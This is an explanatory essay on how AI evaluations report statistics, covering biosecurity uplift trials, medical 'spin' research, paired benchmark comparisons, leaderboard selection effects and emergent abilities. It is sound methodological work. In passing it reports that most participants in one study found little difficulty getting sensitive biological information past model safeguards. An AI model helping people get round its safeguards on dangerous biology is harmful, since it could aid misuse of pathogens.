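A mild gain in test scores doesn't necessarily mean a slight risk, because risk also depends on how many people would try, what else they would need and how much harm they could do. OpenAI measured none of these. "Slight" also sounds like a finding that the effect is small, but the study had too small a sample to measure the gain precisely.

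The reassuring tone of the press coverage was already in OpenAI's report, though. The report uses both "at most" and "mild" in its second paragraph, so a journalist who read only the opening would have reported it fairly. The admission that total accuracy would have been significant on its own is in a footnote.

Specialists also report non-significant results as findings of no effect. The RAND team exercise by Mouton and colleagues found no significant differences, but it was so small that it could have missed a large effect. Yet OpenAI said Mouton and colleagues had concluded that language models "do not increase information access at this time", and Marcus described the exercise as "claiming no effect".

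### Slanted reporting in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer, and call it "spin". *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by the epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, measured how common it is. They searched 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clear primary outcome that was not significant. Two readers checked each of the 72 for wording that emphasised the treatment's benefits anyway or drew attention away from the non-significant result.

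| Part of the report | Reports with spin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 of 72 (18%) | 10% to 29% |
| Results in the abstract | 27 of 72 (38%) | 26% to 50% |
| Conclusions in the abstract | 42 of 72 (58%) | 46% to 70% |
| Conclusions in the main text | 36 of 72 (50%) | 38% to 62% |

Spin was most common in the abstract's conclusions, the part busy people are most likely to read. The researchers counted spin regardless of motive, so these figures do not show how often anyone meant to mislead.

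In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues then tested whether spin changes what readers believe. They took abstracts of cancer trials that had non-significant primary outcomes and spin in their conclusions, and rewrote each without the spin. They randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read an original and 150 to read a rewritten version. On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35, p = 0.030).

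This gap is smaller than the 0.88 points in OpenAI's study, but it was significant because each arm had six times as many people. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 25 clinicians per arm, the same gap would have had a p-value of about 0.38, and a careless writer might have reported that spin has no effect on doctors.

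The abstract also shows why it helps to publish an interval and a p-value together. Clinicians who read the spin rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous. The printed interval is −1.13 to 0.05 and the p-value is 0.034, which can't both be right, because an interval that includes zero should have a p-value above 0.05. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, since −0.05 would put the estimate exactly in the middle of the interval. The later review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* repeats the interval as printed.

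That review covered 35 reports on spin, only two of which examined its effects on readers. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) later studied patients and carers who read news stories about drugs. Those who read stories with spin rated the benefit of the treatment 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points higher in the three trials, and the reported intervals were all well above zero. These gaps are more than twice the one for clinicians, though the readers and materials differed.

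Spin in news stories often begins with the researchers. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from the scientific article to the press release and the news. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news items with the same spin. Of the 24 abstracts without spin, only 3 had press releases with it. Spin appeared in 68% of the news coverage of small trials and 32% of the coverage of larger ones. Assessors who read the news overestimated the treatment's benefit for 41% of the small trials and 5% of the larger ones. These are associations in a small sample, but they suggest that correcting an abstract reduces spin more than complaining about headlines does.

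Spin in these studies meant making a treatment look better than the results justified. An AI company testing for dangerous capabilities has a reason to understate the effect instead, because a finding of no effect helps it release the model. The closest medical parallel is treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) found that poor interpretation of non-significant results was common in abstracts.

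Readers can mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect even when the wording is precise. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* covered 120 treatment comparisons. The results sections of the abstracts described 38 of them (32%) as showing no statistically significant difference. That phrase is correct, but a reader who skips "statistically significant" will read "no difference". Giving the confidence interval next to the phrase makes this misreading less likely.

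### When "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reported that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is much quoted, but the main text labels the interval as an odds-ratio interval, and an odds ratio is not a ratio of accuracies. The text gives the accuracy as approximately 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them.

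An accuracy of 17% is about 3.4 times an accuracy of 5%, so the figure of 4.16 makes sense only as an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to an accuracy of about 18%. If novices with LLMs had been 4.16 times as accurate, they would have scored about 21%.

From a baseline of 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with LLMs. The gain is large and its interval is well above zero, but novices with LLMs still got more than four out of five answers wrong. "Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%" shows both the gain and the low final accuracy, whereas readers can't tell from "4.16 times more accurate" that accuracy started and ended low.

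The choice of measure also determines which test showed the biggest gain:

| Test | Score without LLMs | Score with LLMs | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |

The fourfold gain on the second test was smaller than the gain on the first test by ratio, and smaller than the gain on the coding task by difference. The paper's introduction nevertheless calls the second test's gain the most extreme case.

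The total of 57 participants also needs to be broken down. Ten people without science degrees or similar training answered all the short-question tests, alternating in a fixed pattern between working with and without LLMs. Most questions went to two participants, giving roughly 390 answers, or nearly 40 per person. The other 47 people had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding task each. Having each person work under both conditions removes much of the noise from differences in ability. But 390 answers from ten people provide much less information about how the benefit varies between people than 390 answers from 390 people would, and the interval is reliable only if the analysis accounted for each person giving many answers.

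Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the virology test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. It would be less striking but accurate to say that novices with LLMs and more time outperformed experts.

The abstract and main text also describe another figure differently. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. According to the main text, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments. That figure would include anyone who never mentioned safeguards, so it doesn't show that 89.6% reported little difficulty.

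Its denominator is also unclear. All the percentages in that column of the results fit a total of 77 (89.6% is 69 of 77), and no total of 57 or fewer fits them. The researchers must have counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each test they took. Reporting the result as "69 of 77" would have made this clear.

### Anthropic's uplift ratios

Anthropic has often reported uplift as a ratio, but the largest possible ratio depends on the control group's score. Its limits for Claude Opus 4 were 2.8 and 5 times that score. Because the control group averaged 25%, even a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high, so the trial could not have reached the upper limit.

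Whether the ratio exceeded the lower limit depended heavily on chance in the control group. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio for Claude Opus 4 would have been 2.86 instead of 2.53, which is above the limit, even if people with Claude had done no better. A three-point change in the average would not be unusual in such a small group. A limit on the AI group's score, or on the difference between the groups, would depend less on how a few people without Claude happened to do.

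Anthropic reported that, on a virology task, experts with PhDs did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, as with the internet alone. If the scores were percentages, the control group can't have averaged more than about 51%, because 1.97 times any higher score would exceed 100%. The ratio reveals little else about the scores. Scores of 10% and 20% would give nearly the same ratio as scores of 45% and 89%, but the second pair would be far more worrying.

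The 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview are easier to interpret because they include both scores. Experts averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference of 27 percentage points and a ratio of 1.73. The ratio is smaller than the one for Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that the help was less dangerous, because with a control score of 0.37 the ratio could not have exceeded 2.7.

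The trial had 33 participants. If they had been split evenly between two arms and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval would run from about 13 to 41 points for the difference and from about 1.3 to 2.4 for the ratio. Both assumptions are guesses, so the real interval could be wider or narrower. Even a narrow interval would describe average scores rather than the chance of success, and graders did not consider even the best plan fully viable.

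When a study uses written plans instead of multiple-choice tests, readers also need to know whether the graders knew which participants had access to the AI, how closely the graders agreed, and whether the rubric rewarded longer answers.

Whether the result could have changed a decision is just as important. Anthropic applies its protections to Claude Opus 5 whatever an uplift trial shows, so a ratio reported alongside that decision would be background information rather than the reason for it.

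### A reporting template

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a one-sentence template for reporting results. The sentence states the participants and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison group, the study period, and a limit on how far the finding applies. The guidelines advise reviewers to be suspicious of any claim that doesn't fit this template. They also call for exact p-values, and for the averages, standard deviations and group sizes that later researchers need to combine studies.

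The template has two weaknesses for small safety studies. It describes AI access as having "caused an estimated change", which sounds too definite when the interval includes zero. It also has no place for the scores in each arm or for the size of effect that would matter.

Another reporting standard helps with the second problem. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what AI companies should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Their checklist is for benchmarks, which test a model without human participants, but much of it applies equally well to uplift trials. They ask companies to state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which model version they tested and with what safeguards, how closely human graders agreed, how long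 the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

Some of these details could be dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body instead. OpenAI could have done this with its tasks and rubrics. It had good reason not to publish those, but the same reason doesn't apply to a standard deviation or a p-value.

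Combining the two standards gives a short list, applied here to the experts' accuracy in the GPT-4 study:

| What to report | The GPT-4 study |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and the number in each arm | Biologists with PhDs, 25 per arm |
| Exact AI access and comparison | Research-only GPT-4 plus internet, against internet alone |
| Main outcome, and when it was chosen | OpenAI does not report having chosen one in advance |
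| Average and standard deviation in each arm | Scores in charts, no standard deviation in the text |
| Difference and its 95% interval | 0.88 points, no interval in the text |
| Exact p-value and number of tests | Neither is given |
| Grading | Two experts who did not know the arm, but no measure of their agreement |
| Smallest gain that would matter | OpenAI had not set one |
| Decision that the result could change | None stated |
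| Limits | Written research tasks, up to five hours, no laboratory work |

OpenAI could have filled most of the gaps with numbers it already had. Its opening paragraph might then have read as follows, with the running example's figures standing in for the real interval and p-value:

*We randomly assigned 50 biologists with PhDs to use the internet alone or the internet plus a version of GPT-4 that does not refuse dangerous questions. With GPT-4, they scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% interval −0.09 to 1.85; one-sided p = 0.037 before correction for [number] tests, and not significant after it). The result is compatible with no gain and with a gain of almost two points. We had not decided in advance how large a gain would be dangerous, so we cannot say whether this one is small enough to be safe. Students with the standard version of GPT-4 scored 0.25 points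 higher (−0.7 to 1.2). We tested written answers, not laboratory work.*

This version is longer and less quotable than "at most a mild uplift", but a newspaper could shorten it to the headline "Small study can't rule out that GPT-4 helps biologists with dangerous tasks".

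## Checking comparisons between models for the same faults

Most AI evaluations have no human participants. Researchers give several models the same set of questions, called a benchmark, and compare the percentages they get right. This costs far less than an uplift trial, so researchers can test dozens of models and many versions of each, which gives them more chances to pick a flattering number. Chance affects the results just as it does in a trial, because the questions are a sample, as participants are. Developers often omit any measure of the resulting uncertainty. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-bench and OSWorld, whose creators published scores without confidence intervals or significance tests.

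### Two models on the same 200 questions

Suppose model A gets 84% of 200 questions right and model B gets 80%. If each had answered its own random set of questions, the standard errors would be √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200) = 2.6 points for A and 2.8 points for B. The standard error of the gap would be √(2.6² + 2.8²) = 3.8 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z ≈ 1.0, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.30.

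But the models answered the same questions, so an analyst can compare them question by question:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 154 | 14 |
| A wrong | 6 | 26 |

The 180 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong give no information about which is better. Of the other 20, only A was right on 14 and only B was right on 6. If the models were equally good, each of those 20 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time. Marcus's coin-toss argument failed because the same people did all five tasks, but it works here if the questions are unrelated. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version to check whether a model has lost accuracy after its developers made it cheaper to run.

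Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both models. With separate sets of questions, one model might get a harder set by chance, but with shared questions the difficulty affects both models and mostly cancels out. The standard error of the gap falls from 3.8 to 2.2 points, the same reduction as tripling the number of questions would give. The approximate 95% interval narrows from between −3.5 and 11.5 points to between −0.3 and 8.3, which still includes zero.

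Readers can't work out the paired result from the two percentages. All of these results fit scores of 84% and 80%:

| Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.27 |

Developers should therefore publish the results for each question, or at least these two counts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the paired difference and its standard error whenever two models take the same test. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes about 970 questions. If A's true lead were 4 points and the models disagreed as often as they do here, detecting it would take about 480 questions with pairing and 1,440 without.

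Pairing gave a smaller benefit in a real comparison. *PaperCritic* (2026) compared a small model that reviews scientific papers with five leading models on 100 papers. The small model scored 5.8 points higher than one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a paired 95% interval from −0.75 to 12.6. Treating the two scores as independent would have widened the margin of error from about 6.7 to 8.1 points. The intervals for the other four models exclude zero, but the paper states that its intervals were not adjusted for multiple comparisons, so readers know to be more cautious about those four results.

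The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as a benchmark ranks more models. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, the chance of finding at least one significant difference would be about 37% without a correction. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

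### Related questions and repeated runs

Questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that treating the questions as unrelated gave one model's score a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for the groups gave 1.34 points. The test therefore gives about as much information as 1,000 unrelated questions.

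To calculate a clustered standard error, the analyst adds up how far the scores in each group of questions, such as those about one passage, are above or below the model's overall average, then squares each group's total. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole passage, the totals are large and the standard error grows, whereas unrelated deviations mostly cancel out. When comparing two models, the analyst does the same with the differences between their scores on each question.

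Repeated runs create a similar problem. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often ask it several times. If they asked each of the 200 questions ten times, got the same average scores and treated the 2,000 answers as independent, z would rise from 1.0 to 3.3 and the p-value would fall to about 0.001, even though they had added no questions.

The correct method is to average the answers to each question first, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. Suppose half the variance in model B's scores comes from differences between questions and half from inconsistent answers to the same question. Ten runs would then reduce the standard error of its score from 2.8 to 2.1 points, and no number of runs could reduce it below 2.0. Treating the answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which is too low.

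The right standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. If only these 200 questions matter, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and the standard error after ten runs is about 0.6 points. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider range. Safety claims usually concern the wider range, because people seeking dangerous help won't limit themselves to the benchmark's questions.

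Automated grading adds errors that more questions may not remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the usual standard errors leave out how much scores depend on the choice of AI grader and the wording of its instructions. In tests of safety and political ideology, they were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that AI graders can also favour long answers and models from their own family, and proposes measuring the grader's biases during the evaluation. Pairing does not remove such a bias if it helps one model more than the other.

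### Picking the best of several variants

Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, tests them all on 200 questions and publishes only the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors too high. The published score will therefore overstate the variant's accuracy by about 4 points, which is the whole gap between models A and B.

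The inflation is smaller if the variants answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.67 between their answers, as in the comparison of A and B:

| Equally good variants tested | Inflation if scores are independent | Inflation with a correlation of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 2.5 points |
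| 50 | 6.4 points | 3.7 points |

Choosing the best variant is fine, but its winning score is a biased estimate of its ability. Testing the winner on new questions removes the bias. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network that includes the UK and the US, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70% to 80% of a benchmark to adjust the test set-up and keeping the rest for the final result. With only 200 questions, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final test and a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so removing the bias this way would make the result of a small benchmark much less precise.

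Public rankings inflate the top score even when every company submits only one model, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, they estimated that the two leaders' shared score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025, 7 were smaller than 0.9 points. The researchers could not clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 models.

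### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard.

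To test the effect of choosing the best of several variants, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine between them. The researchers also simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent estimates of the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. On Arena's Elo-style scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of direct comparisons.

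LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. In its own simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points, which would fade as new votes came in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that choosing a variant that really is better is not a statistical error, and that helping companies do so is part of a benchmark's job.

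LMArena is right that chance could produce the 17-point gap between the identical copies, which is only about 1.1 standard errors if the published margins are 95% intervals. But a company that can choose the better of two such scores benefits from that chance variation. Those margins imply a standard error of about 11 points per score, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 24 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points would require a standard error of about 5. Much of the disagreement about luck is therefore about how many votes each variant receives. Neither calculation supports a gain of 100 points from luck alone.

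Small amounts of data can also decide which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 2 of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

The developer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address companies' ability to hide their lower scores. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets companies test several variants privately. Arena marks a pre-release score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes reduce the inflation, but if Arena added 2,000 of them to 3,000 old ones, about 60% of the inflation would remain. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants each company could test. Publishing every score would show readers how many variants a company had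 to choose from.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain suddenly. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that continuous metrics show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes".

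For example, suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and researchers count it as correct only if every digit is right. If errors on different digits are independent, steady progress on each digit looks like a jump:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored earlier results with measures that gave partial credit, and most of the sudden jumps became gradual. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

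Later researchers found jumps that a change of metric did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two knowledge tests as they trained. Performance began to improve sharply once the models' average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy or the probability the models assigned to the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition from different random starting points still fell into two separate groups under a continuous measure.

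The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counted as emergence. If four increasingly large models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the jump from 20% to 90% would not meet that cut-off. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that an all-or-nothing score can create a jump, but the later results show that such scoring does not explain every jump. Safety evaluations, like studies with human participants, should therefore report both partial progress and complete success.

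### Recent safety evaluations and official guidance

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark on chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale developed it with a US government centre at NIST that is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on 600 questions. The average score was about 50%, and the best was about 67%.

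A score of 67% on 600 unrelated questions has a 95% interval of about 63% to 71%. If the questions come in related groups, the interval is wider. Thirty models make 435 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about 22 pairs would differ significantly without a correction. Ranking the models therefore requires every model's score, the paired differences and a correction for the number of comparisons, not just the average and top scores.

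*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models' behavioural tendencies change, uses several of these safeguards. It compares models on the same questions and resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question are not independent. It also fixes in advance how small a difference counts as equivalence. As a further check, it compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. If these comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level much more than 5% of the time, the error bars would be too narrow.

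The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues for chemical and biological tests requires at least a measure of uncertainty, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Their sample wording describes a model that averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. The best run can matter in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a malicious user can also try repeatedly. But readers need the average and the number of runs to judge how much of the higher figure is due to luck.

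Official guidance on benchmarks is recent. NIST opened its first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, to public comment in January 2026 and published its report on statistical models the following month. That report recommends considering statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability together, which often give more precise results but require more assumptions. UK AISI's *HiBayES* offers a similar approach that accounts for how tasks are grouped and can work with very few results per test.

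The international guidance NAAIMES published in July recommends using power analysis to choose the number of questions, running each question several times and reporting intervals or standard errors. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators need other sources to help them decide whether one model is really better than another. It also calls pre-registration best practice and recommends that evaluators agree on their experiments before they start setting up the model for testing. For a comparison between models, that plan should include the number of variants.
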